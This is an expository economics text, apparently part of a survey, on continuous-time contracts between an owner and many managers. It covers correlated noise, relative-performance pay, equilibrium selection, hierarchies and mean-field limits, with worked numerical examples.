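The noises may be correlated. Every manager has a continuation value W_i, and because the contract can use everyone's output, W_i may respond to all of it. The martingale argument therefore gives each manager a row of sensitivities:

$$dW_i=r\big(W_i-u(c_i)+h(a_i)\big)dt+r\sum_{j=1}^NY_{ij}\,(dX_j-a_j\,dt).$$

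A manager who affects only his own output chooses the effort that maximises Y_ii a′ − h(a′). His sensitivities to the other managers' outputs expose him to risk but don't change his effort. The maximisation condition assumes that his colleagues exert the effort the contract recommends, so the efforts form a Nash equilibrium, in which no manager gains by deviating alone.

The owner's best profit is a function of all N promises. By Itô's lemma,

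$$F=\max\Big\{\sum_i\Big[a_i-c_i+\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_i}\big(W_i-u(c_i)+h(a_i)\big)\Big]+\frac r2\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial W_i\partial W_j}\Big\},$$

where rS_ij dt is the covariance of the surprises in W_i and W_j, divided by r. She chooses pay, effort and the whole table of sensitivities.

### When the problem splits

Suppose that the noises are independent and that each manager's effort affects only his own output and cost. Try the sum of N separate profit functions,

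$$F(W_1,\dots,W_N)=F_1(W_1)+\dots+F_N(W_N).$$

All the cross-derivatives are then zero. Since each F_i is concave and a nonzero Y_ij with j ≠ i would add risk without adding effort, the owner sets every such Y_ij to zero. The problem reduces to Sannikov's equation, solved once for each manager. In his example, an owner who has promised one manager 0.14 and another 0.4 earns 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. With ten managers and a grid of 100 points per promise, solving the problems separately requires 1,000 values of F, while solving them jointly would require 10²⁰.

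When two managers' noises are correlated, each manager's contract depends on both projects' outputs, but the owner's value can still be the sum of a separate function for each manager. If the correlation is ρ, then for a given Y₁₁ the owner minimises the risk in W₁ by setting Y₁₂ = −ρY₁₁, which leaves a variance proportional to σ²(1 − ρ²). The sum F₁ + F₂ still solves the HJB equation, with this smaller variance in place of σ². At ρ = 0.8, the cost of risk falls by 64%, and where F′ = −1 and F″ = −2 in Sannikov's example, the best effort rises from 0.43 to 0.53. The sum remains a solution only if the owner can still see a project's output after its manager has retired. If the project closes when he retires, the owner can no longer use its output to filter common noise out of the other manager's contract, so the value of one manager's promise depends on the other's.

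The values are also linked if one manager's effort makes another's more productive, if the managers care how they compare with each other, if the owner is risk-averse, or if the managers share a limit, such as a cap on total pay. If u = √c and one more unit of promised utility costs the owner 1 for the first manager and 1.4 for the second, she would pay them 0.25 and 0.49 without a cap. If the cap is half that total, she halves both payments, and each manager's pay then depends on what she has promised the other.

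With a shared limit, she may compare the managers even if their noises are independent. Holding Y₁₁ and Y₂₂ fixed, her best choice is

$$Y_{12}=-Y_{22}\,\frac{\partial^2F/\partial W_1\partial W_2}{\partial^2F/\partial W_1^2}.$$

If promising more to one manager makes promises to the other more expensive, both derivatives are negative and so is Y₁₂. The first manager then loses when the second does well, which keeps the owner from owing a lot to both at once.

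### Pay for relative performance

Holmström and Milgrom's setting gives explicit numbers. Keep the values from the one-manager example (R = 2, k = 1, σ² = 0.5 and a risk-neutral owner), where the best contract gave him half of his output. Now pay each of two managers a constant plus y times his own output and z times his colleague's. His effort is y/k, and the owner earns from him, per year and before the fixed payment,

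$$\frac yk-\frac{y^2}{2k}-\tfrac12R\sigma^2\,(y^2+2\rho yz+z^2).$$

The best z is −ρy, and therefore

$$y=\frac1{1+kR\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)} .$$

At ρ = 0.8, y is 0.735 and z is −0.588.

| Correlation of the noises | Weight on own output | Weight on colleague's output | Owner's profit per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.735 | +0.588 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | −0.286 | 0.286 |
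| 0.8 | 0.735 | −0.588 | 0.368 |
| 0.95 | 0.911 | −0.866 | 0.456 |

If she could see effort, she would earn 0.5 from each manager. A correlation of 0.8 therefore recovers almost half of what hidden effort costs her. The variance of a manager's pay also falls, from 0.125 to 0.097 a year, even though his pay depends more on his own output. If a bad market lowers both outputs by 1, his pay falls by only 0.147. She doesn't insure him completely against the market, because his colleague's output also depends on luck unrelated to the market.

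When the noises are negatively correlated, the weight on the colleague's output is positive. A good result by the colleague then suggests that the manager had bad luck, so the manager receives some compensation for it.

Koo, Shim and Sung (2008), in *Optimal Multi‐Agent Performance Measures for Team Contracts*, proved that each manager's best contract is linear in everyone's output. They split the performance measure into two uncorrelated parts. Only one is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about the manager's effort. If the owner is risk-neutral, only that part remains, which in the example is X₁ − 0.8X₂.

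The second part appears when the owner is risk-averse, because she wants the managers to carry some of her risk. If her risk aversion is also 2, the weights at ρ = 0.8 become 0.814 and −0.113. We can rewrite the first manager's variable pay as

$$0.814\,(X_1-0.8X_2)+0.538\,X_2 ,$$

and the second term is there purely to share risk. An economist who saw a weight of only −0.113 might conclude that the firm hardly filters out common luck, when in fact two large effects nearly cancel.

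Koo and colleagues also found that team contracts sometimes give weaker incentives than separate ones. With independent noises and the same risk-averse owner, a separate contract gives each manager two-thirds of his own output, while a team contract gives him three-fifths of his own and one-fifth of his colleague's. Because the colleague can bear some of the risk of the manager's project, the owner can put less of it on the manager.

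### When managers can reach each other's projects

A negative weight on a colleague's output rewards a manager for reducing it. Suppose each manager can add b to the other's output, or subtract it, at a cost of 2.5b². With the risk-neutral owner and ρ = 0.8, the weights shrink to 0.591 and −0.227. Each manager still sabotages the other slightly (b = −0.045), and the owner's profit per manager drops from 0.368 to 0.273, which eliminates most of the gain from comparing them.

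*Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents* (Elie and Possamaï, 2016) studies managers who can help or harm any project and who want their own to outperform the others. Manager i's utility depends on his pay plus δ_i times the difference between his project's final value and the average of the others'. All payments come at a fixed date T, and everyone has exponential utility.

Let there be two managers and two projects with independent noise, keep k = 1, R = 2, σ² = 0.5 and the risk-neutral owner, and make it as easy to work on either project. One more unit of output on the first project is worth

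$$1+\delta_1-\delta_2$$

to the owner. She gets the unit itself. The first manager enjoys it, so she can pay him δ₁ less, and the second dislikes it, so she has to pay him δ₂ more. Each manager's best effort on a project is half of that project's worth. If δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0, both managers put an effort of 0.75 into the first project and 0.25 into the second. The competitive manager gets help because letting him win is cheaper than paying him.

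He receives a quarter of his own project's value and three-quarters of his colleague's because he already cares about beating his colleague, and the contract has to offset that before it can set the incentives the owner wants. At δ₁ = 1.5, the second project is worth −0.5, and both managers work to reduce its value, including the one in charge of it.

Earlier work on employees who envy each other's wages mostly found that envy harms the firm. Here the managers compare results instead, and in the example the owner's profit is 1 + (δ₁ − δ₂)², so she gains from hiring managers who differ in competitiveness. Equally competitive managers are worth no more to her than ones indifferent to each other's results, because one's pleasure in winning cancels the other's pain in losing. Elie and Possamaï conclude that she should never hire two equally competitive managers, but their formula doesn't quite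 support this. When effort is visible, the best difference is zero if the cost of risk is high enough relative to the productivity of effort and the two projects are equally costly and risky. They also assume that she knows how competitive each applicant is, and leave open what happens if she doesn't.

### Does an equilibrium exist?

With one manager, the BSDE for his continuation value has a solution under fairly general conditions. Several managers give a system of such equations. Measured in money, each W_i must satisfy

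$$dW_i=-\Big(\sum_jY_{ij}\,b_j(a^*)-h_i(a_i^*)-\tfrac12R_i\,S_{ii}\Big)dt+\sum_jY_{ij}\,dX_j ,$$

and end at manager i's final pay plus what he gets from winning or losing. Here b_j is the average growth of output j, and a* is the list of everyone's efforts. The equations are linked because a* depends on all the rows of sensitivities. Elie and Possamaï prove that, under some integrability conditions, each Nash equilibrium corresponds to exactly one solution of the system and each solution to one equilibrium.

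S_ii contains squares and products of the sensitivities. Solutions of a single equation with such terms are well understood, but Frei and dos Reis show that a system of these equations can have no solution, even in cases that look harmless. Elie and Possamaï cite this work and therefore restrict the owner to contracts for which an equilibrium exists, arguing that she would never offer a contract if she couldn't predict how hard people would work under it. *Moral hazard in welfare economics* (Mastrolia, 2017) extends their result to other utility functions and gives conditions under which the system has a solution.

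Luo and Saigal (2017), in *A Note on the Multi-Agent Contracts in Continuous Time*, object that this assumes an equilibrium exists without proving it. They look for an equilibrium at each instant, taking everyone's pay and sensitivities as given. Their main conditions are that output and utility are smooth and concave, that a manager's effort always affects his output, that effort eventually becomes too unpleasant to continue, and that a manager who idles never has negative utility. The best replies then form convex sets that vary continuously enough for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. The theorem gives an equilibrium, which is a list of efforts in which each is a best reply to the others.

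The objection matters less for an owner who starts from promises and sensitivities and runs W forwards. Elie and Possamaï need the BSDE system in order to cover an arbitrary pay rule, but this owner needs only an equilibrium at each instant. The linear contract meets that condition because its sensitivities don't depend on past results and, when efforts simply add up, no manager's best effort depends on what the others do.

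Luo and Saigal's model lets each W_i respond only to manager i's output, although his pay may depend on everyone's promises. The martingale representation theorem would let W_i respond to every manager's output. With the correlated noise of the earlier example, ignoring the other managers' outputs would cost the owner 0.118 a year per manager. The model also needs a neutral "messenger", who knows every contract and tells the managers which efforts form the equilibrium, because each manager shares only his own output with the owner.

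### Which equilibrium will they play?

The agents' choices of effort may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two managers run a single project and can each work or idle. One working alone adds 0.4 a year to output, and both together add 1.4. Work costs each of them 0.3.

A manager whose colleague works adds 1 by working too, so a sensitivity of 0.3 is enough to make him work. If his colleague idles, he adds only 0.4 and needs a sensitivity of 0.75. At any sensitivity between 0.3 and 0.75, both working and both idling are equilibria.

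The owner can remove the bad equilibrium by raising only one manager's sensitivity to slightly above 0.75, so that he works whatever his colleague does. The colleague knows this, so a sensitivity slightly above 0.3 is enough to make him work too. This treats identical managers differently, and the total variance of their promises is still 3.6 times as high as if she gave each of them 0.3 and relied on both to work.

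Breaking ties in the owner's favour is harmless with one manager, because he is indifferent between his best replies. With several managers, one equilibrium can be much better for them than another, and they have no reason to pick the one the owner prefers. Elie and Possamaï assume that the managers share a rule, for example choosing the equilibrium with the highest total utility, and let the owner decide only when the rule leaves a tie.

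Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, show how wishful thinking can hurt an owner. In their example, she has two options, and each gives two agents a game with two equilibria. Her payoff is minus the sum of the agents' payoffs.

| Owner's option | Agents' payoffs in the two equilibria | Owner's best case | Owner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 each, or 3 each | −4 | −6 |
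| Second | 1 each, or 100 each | −2 | −200 |

An optimistic owner chooses the second option because she hopes for −2, although the first guarantees her −6. The agents prefer 100 to 1, so she gets −200.

Li and colleagues therefore let the owner maximise her payoff in the worst equilibrium. They include approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small ε by deviating, and then let ε shrink to zero. In another of their examples, the only exact equilibrium is for both agents to do nothing, and the owner's expected payoff is 4. But if both agents work extremely hard, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing his effort, and an owner who allows for this can count on at most 1. Real people don't optimise exactly, so the lower figure seems safer to plan on.

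To compute the worst case, they drop the requirement that efforts form an equilibrium and add a penalty for each agent's distance from his best reply. As the penalty grows, the owner's value in the new problem rises to her worst-case value, provided the model's functions are bounded and approximate equilibria exist. She now plays against an imaginary opponent who picks the agents' efforts. Her choices may depend on output but can't react to the opponent's, and a plan that is best at the start may not be best later, so the usual HJB equation fails. Li and colleagues propose one in which the state is a probability distribution, and they outline how it would apply to a principal with several agents. They derive it only heuristically, under assumptions that their problem violates, so a full solution is still missing.

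Mastrolia instead considers a planner who dictates the managers' efforts for their common good. These efforts are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other efforts would make one manager better off without making another worse off. Mastrolia finds that the owner sometimes gains from having such a planner.

In the two-manager example with a risk-neutral owner, the owner gains from cooperation between the managers if the correlation ρ between their noises is below 0.5, and loses from it if ρ is higher. At ρ = 0.8, the contract that is best when the managers act separately pays a manager 0.735 for each extra unit of his output and takes 0.588 from his colleague. A planner who maximises the managers' total payoff counts only the difference and sets each manager's effort at 0.147. If the owner foresees this, she pays both managers the same share of total output and earns 0.263 from each, instead of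 the 0.368 she earns when they act separately. With independent noises, the planner raises her earnings from each manager from 0.25 to 0.333, because the managers respond to their joint share of each output while splitting its risk.

### Managers who hire workers

In large firms, the owner rarely writes every contract. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (Hubert, 2020) models an owner who contracts with a manager, who in turn contracts with the workers. The workers and the manager each produce an output. The manager sees the workers' outputs but not their efforts, and the owner sees only the net benefit, which is total output minus the workers' pay.

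The manager can change the volatility of the net benefit even if nobody can change the volatility of any output. If a worker receives a share y of his output, the firm is left with noise of (1 − y)σ, so the manager's choice of y determines how much risk passes to the worker. The manager's own contract must therefore account for his control of volatility, and the best one depends on both the net benefit and its realised variance.

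In a small example, the owner wants the manager to give his worker a smaller share of output than he would choose himself. The manager and the one worker both have k = 1, R = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the owner is risk-neutral, and the worker's pay depends only on his own output. The owner gives the manager 45% of the net benefit. Left alone, the manager would give the worker 59% of the worker's output, because he bears 45% of the cost of paying the worker for risk but all of his own risk. The owner would prefer 55%, and gets it by paying the manager about 0.11 for each unit of realised variance, which makes him willing to keep more risk. Hubert suggests that stock options could serve this purpose, since their value rises with volatility.

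Jaeyoung Sung studied this hierarchy in 2015 with a one-period model and linear contracts, arguing that these simplifications would lose nothing. Hubert shows that they lower the owner's profit, because the realised variance can't be computed from one observation per period. In the small example, the loss is about half a percent of that profit.

A hierarchy also makes the owner's problem smaller. In Hubert's general model, she needs one state variable and two controls for each manager directly below her, however many workers those managers have. With five managers and a hundred workers, she tracks five states. This is partly because she sees five summaries instead of a hundred outputs, so she can't compare workers in different teams. The managers can still use the outputs they see, and in general a worker's contract depends on his colleagues' results as well as his own. The reduction requires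 further assumptions about how the net benefits evolve. These assumptions hold in the usual examples.

### Two players and no principal

The same method works when nobody writes a contract. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time*, Sannikov (2007) studies two players, such as business partners, who choose hidden actions and see only noisy signals of them. Each player needs the prospect of a better future to behave well today, and that future depends on how both will behave. The state is the pair of continuation values W = (W₁, W₂), and the aim is to find every pair that can be achieved in equilibrium.

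A geometric argument gives the boundary of that set. At a boundary point, W must move along the boundary, because noise in any other direction would immediately push it out of the set. If the boundary slopes down at 45 degrees, one player loses whatever the other gains from a good signal, as in a contract based purely on relative performance. This fits the result of Sannikov and Skrzypacz that Brownian news provides incentives only through transfers. Where the boundary is horizontal, W₂ doesn't move, so the second player can't be rewarded or punished and does what is best for him at that moment.

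On a curved boundary, even movement along the tangent carries W outwards on average, and the drift has to bring it back. Let g(a) be the players' current payoffs from actions a, n the outward direction at W, and r²v² the variance per unit of time of the movement along the boundary that these actions require. The drift of W is r(W − g(a)), so it pulls inwards at the rate r n·(g(a) − W). The noise pushes outwards at half the curvature times r²v². Setting the two equal gives

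$$\text{curvature}=\max_a\frac{2\,n\cdot\big(g(a)-W\big)}{r\,v(a)^2}.$$

If the current payoffs lie 0.05 beyond the boundary, r = 0.1 and v² = 0.5, the curvature is 2, so the boundary bends like a circle of radius 0.5. Solving this differential equation traces the boundary, and the maximising actions describe an equilibrium that reaches each point on it. The original proof contained a mistake in a matrix of second derivatives. *Corrigendum to "Games With Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time"* (Hashimoto, 2010) repaired the proof by adding one harmless assumption.

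Sannikov's equation for the owner's profit is a special case of the curvature equation, in which the curve is the owner's profit F(W) plotted against the manager's promised value W. The current payoffs are u(c) − h(a) for the manager and a − c for the owner. The owner has committed to the contract, so only the manager needs incentives, and v² = σ²γ(a)²(1 + F′(W)²). Substituting these into the curvature equation gives the formula for F″(W) that Sannikov solves by shooting.

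With three or more players the boundary is a surface, and a partial differential equation takes the place of the ordinary one.

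## Very many agents

An electricity company with a million customers can't solve an equation with a million promises as variables. Its problem can still be easier than that of an owner with ten managers, because no single customer noticeably affects the total. Suppose a firm pays each manager for beating the average of all managers, himself included. His own work raises that average, so he loses a tenth of his incentive if there are ten managers and a thousandth if there are a thousand.

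If the managers' noises are independent, luck also has little effect on the average. With σ = 1, the average of 10,000 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.01 after a year. Each manager can therefore treat the population's behavior as predictable and respond to it. If these responses together produce the behavior the managers predicted, they form a mean-field equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for infinitely many players.

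### One manager and a population

Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2016), in *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents*, used this idea to extend the reduction theorem to infinitely many identical managers. Each manager's output follows

$$dX=b(X,\mu,q,a)\,dt+\sigma\,dB ,$$

where μ is the distribution of everyone's output and q the distribution of everyone's effort. His growth rate b may depend on both, for example because colleagues who work hard make him more productive.

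First, guess μ and q. The representative manager then faces an ordinary one-person problem. If he gets a final payment ξ and nobody discounts, his continuation value solves the BSDE

$$dW=-\max_{a}\{Y\,b(X,\mu,q,a)-h(a)\}\,dt+Y\,dX,\qquad W_T=U(\xi).$$

The solution gives his sensitivity Y and his best effort. The guess is consistent if, when he works that hard, his output has the distribution μ and his effort has the distribution q. Elie and colleagues prove that each solution of the BSDE that meets this condition gives an equilibrium, and that each equilibrium in their class gives such a solution. A single equation and a condition on distributions thus replace the linked system that a finite team needs, which has one equation per manager.

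As with finite teams, the owner may offer only contracts that have an equilibrium, and she chooses W₀ and Y and solves the equation forward in time. But the equations for X and W now contain the distribution of their own solutions, which makes them McKean–Vlasov equations. *Agency problem and mean field system of agents with moral hazard* (2022) derives the same kind of system for agents who also have accidents, which make both output and W jump.

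### A differential equation over distributions

The owner's state variable is now the joint distribution of outputs and promises, and her profit F is a function of that distribution. The HJB equation for F therefore depends on how F changes with the distribution.

The derivative of F at an output level x measures how much F changes, per manager moved, when the output of managers at x shifts slightly. If F is average output, the derivative is 1 everywhere. If F is the variance of output, the derivative is 2(x − m), where m is the average, so slightly raising a manager's output increases the variance if that manager is above average and reduces it if the manager is below.

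The HJB equation then sums one contribution from each manager. This contribution is the drift of his output and promise times the derivative at his position, plus the usual second-derivative term for his noise. Independent shocks to different managers cancel out in the total. A common shock moves all the managers together, so it adds a further term for each pair.

A computer can't put every possible distribution on a grid, and the equation may have no smooth solution. The explicit solutions come from cases where a simple guess for F solves the equation.

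### A case with an explicit solution

Let both parties be risk-neutral, let effort cost a²/2, and let output follow

$$dX=(a+\alpha X+\beta m+\delta\bar a-\gamma V)\,dt+\sigma\,dB .$$

Here m is average output, ā is average effort and V is the variance of output across managers. A project grows faster when its own output is high (α), when the output of other projects is high (β) and when colleagues work hard (δ). It grows more slowly when output varies widely across managers (γ).

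Start with γ = 0. If everyone does one more unit of work at time t, average output rises by 1 + δ at once and grows at the rate α + β from then on. The owner therefore wants

$$a_t=Y_t=(1+\delta)\,e^{(\alpha+\beta)(T-t)} .$$

With α = 0, β = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and five years to go, this is about 1.98, and it falls to 1.2 by the end. Selling each manager his project is no longer enough, because he would ignore what his work does for the others and choose effort of 1 throughout. The best contract is

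$$\xi=\text{constant}+(1+\delta)X_T+\beta(1+\delta)\int_0^Te^{(\alpha+\beta)(T-t)}X_t\,dt .$$

In the example, the contract pays a manager 1.2 for each unit of final output and something extra for earlier output, which helped his colleagues. A lower fixed payment offsets this. When δ and γ are both zero, the best effort is exactly the same with N managers as with infinitely many.

Elie and colleagues also conclude that γ has no effect on effort, which they attribute to risk neutrality. This can't be right, because if unequal results slow everyone down, the owner gains by asking managers who have fallen behind to work harder than those who are ahead. A small adjustment reduces V in proportion to its size, but its cost is proportional to the square of its size. For α = β = δ = 0 and γ = σ = T = 1, with all projects starting at zero, equal effort earns the owner nothing per manager, before subtracting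 the payment each manager requires to sign. Effort that depends on how far behind a manager is can earn her about 0.11.

### Managers who influence others more

Identical managers are a poor model of most firms. Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren (2026), in *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents*, give each manager a position u between 0 and 1 in a network. G(u, v) measures how strongly output at position v raises growth at position u. With N managers,

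$$dX_i=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^NG_{ij}X_j+a_i\Big)dt+dB_i .$$

Both parties are again risk-neutral and effort costs a²/2. In the limit, the best sensitivity solves

$$-\frac{\partial Y(t,u)}{\partial t}=\int_0^1G(v,u)\,Y(t,v)\,dv,\qquad Y(T,u)=1 .$$

At the deadline, a unit of output is worth 1 to the owner whoever produces it. Before then, it also raises the growth of other projects, and the integral adds up those gains, including the ones that the others pass on. The contract for position u is

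$$\xi=W_0(u)+\int_0^TY\,dX-\int_0^T\Big(\tfrac12Y^2+Y\int_0^1G(u,v)\,m_t(v)\,dv\Big)dt ,$$

where W₀(u) is what the manager requires to sign and m_t(v) is average output at position v. The last integral takes back the growth he owes to others and the part of his reward that exceeds his cost of effort. His effort equals Y.

Suppose that a manager's influence is proportional to his position, with G(u, v) = 2v, and that the contract lasts a year. Then Y = 1 + 2u(e^(T−t) − 1):

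| Position u | Sensitivity at the start | After six months | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.44 | 2.30 | 1 |

Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove in general that if no influence is negative, a manager with more influence over everyone gets steeper pay and works harder. The difference shrinks towards the deadline because the effects of his work have less time to spread.

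They also compute the owner's profit for four networks with the same total influence. Profit is 1.62 if managers mostly affect their neighbours, 1.53 in a firm-wide hierarchy, 1.69 with separate hierarchical teams, and 1.84 if a small core has most of the influence, compared with 1.60 if everyone has equal influence. Concentrating influence can therefore raise profit, but a firm-wide hierarchy lowers it. The managers at the top of that hierarchy affect many others who have little influence themselves, so the effect soon dies out.

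The owner can give N managers the limiting contract by setting manager i's sensitivity to the formula's value at u = i/N. This contract has a unique Nash equilibrium, and Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that her profit falls short of that from the best contract for N managers by at most a constant times 1/N. The loss is in fact of order 1/N². Her profit is quadratic in effort, so she loses half the average squared error in the sensitivities, and those errors are of order 1/N.

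With ten managers in the example, the top manager's best sensitivity starts at 4.64 instead of the limit's 4.44, but using the limiting contract lowers the owner's profit by less than 0.1%. The limit is much less accurate as an estimate of the profit itself, giving 1.72 when ten managers at positions 0.1 to 1 earn her 1.96, because their average influence is higher than the population's. An owner can also use an approximate description of the network, since a small error in G changes the best efforts only slightly.

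### Weather and electricity demand

A common shock doesn't average out, but a large population reveals it. In the relative-performance example with correlation ρ between any two managers' noises, the average of very many outputs shows the common part of the noise exactly. Only a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance is left for the manager to bear, and his share becomes

$$y=\frac1{1+kR\sigma^2(1-\rho)} .$$

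At ρ = 0.8, with the same values as before, the owner pays each manager 0.833 times the difference between his output and the average. She earns 0.25 from a single manager, 0.368 from each of two, 0.409 from each of ten and 0.417 from each in the limit. Most of the gain comes from adding the first few colleagues.

*Mean-field moral hazard for optimal energy demand response management* (Élie, Hubert and colleagues, 2019) applies this to an electricity producer who pays households to use less power and use it more steadily. Each household's consumption depends on chance events of its own and on weather that affects everyone. The producer sees every meter, but privacy rules stop her from basing one household's payment on another's consumption. She can still use anonymous statistics, and because she can infer the weather from them, a contract based on them is equivalent to one based on the weather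 itself.

With parameters calibrated in earlier work on demand response, this raises both a risk-neutral producer's utility and households' efforts to cut average consumption by up to 50%, compared with contracts that use only the household's own consumption. For a producer with the calibrated risk aversion, utility rises by up to 15% and these efforts by up to 30%. Efforts to make consumption steadier improve by at most 3 to 4%. All these gains shrink as the weather explains less of the variation in consumption.

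The two cases differ because a risk-averse producer, like the risk-averse owner of a team, also adds a payment solely to share risk. If households' luck were independent, her total costs per household would become predictable as she added customers, and she would behave as if she were risk-neutral. When households share the same weather, her risk remains however many customers she has.

### Equilibria that nobody can change

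A large population can still have several equilibria. Suppose work costs each manager 0.3 and adds 0.4 + 0.6p to his output, where p is the fraction of managers who work. With a sensitivity of 0.5, there is one equilibrium in which everyone works and another in which everyone idles. In a team of two, if one manager works, the other wants to work too. In a large population, a single manager has a negligible effect on p, and at least a third of the managers have to work before the rest want to.

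The owner's remedy for a team of two is still effective if she ranks the managers. She gives the first a sensitivity just above 0.75 and lowers it down the ranking to 0.3 for the last. Each manager then works if he expects those ranked above him to work. The average variance of their promises is 2.5 times what it would be if she gave everyone 0.3 and hoped for the good equilibrium. Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï avoid this extra variance by letting the owner choose the equilibrium.

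Insurance raises the same difficulty. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) studies a one-period model in which firms can buy insurance against cyberattacks. A firm's losses depend on its own security and on the average security of all firms. The insurer inspects each firm imperfectly before setting the firm's premium, and each firm decides whether to buy. Average security must be consistent with the choices of both insured and uninsured firms.

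Cohen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that it is unique if firms affect each other only weakly and further conditions hold. The uniqueness result doesn't cover the insurer's hardest case, in which one firm's breach easily spreads to others. When there are several equilibria, the insurer can rank contracts by the best or the worst result each might produce. Under either ranking, some contract comes as close as she likes to the upper limit on value, but there may be no contract that reaches it.

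### What convergence requires

Explicit formulas make it easy to compare N agents with the limit, but few models have them. Djete (2023), in *Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, proves convergence without them. As the number of agents grows, contracts that are nearly optimal for finitely many agents have limits, and every such limit is optimal for the infinite population. Conversely, one can use an optimal contract for the infinite population to construct nearly optimal contracts for large finite groups. The owner therefore loses little by basing the shared part of pay on the distribution of outputs and efforts, without tracking who produced what.

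The theorem assumes that feasible efforts and payments form closed, bounded and convex sets, and that growth rates are bounded and don't change abruptly with outputs or their distribution. Djete notes that the bounds can be relaxed. The theorem also requires that noise never vanish, and it adds a further convexity condition so that the owner gains nothing from mixing efforts or payments. These conditions allow common shocks, which many earlier models left out and which Alonso Alvarez and colleagues leave for future work.

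Other restrictions matter more for contracts. Agents can't control volatility, whereas the households in the electricity model do. An agent's payoff must also be the sum of one part that depends on his own results and another that depends on the population. This excludes the relative-performance contract above, because a risk-averse manager has a single utility function over the difference between his results and the population's. The finite-group result also uses approximate equilibria and lets the owner pick the one she likes best, an optimistic assumption that Li and colleagues warn against.

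The limit also fails if one agent stays important as the population grows. Suppose one manager's output raises the growth of every other project by a fifth of that output, however many projects there are. With a year left, a unit of his output is worth 20.8 to an owner with 100 projects and 200.8 to one with 1,000, so his best sensitivity does not converge as the number of projects grows. His bad luck also slows every other project at once. The owner has to track the manager's output and promised value as separate state variables, alongside the distribution for everyone else.
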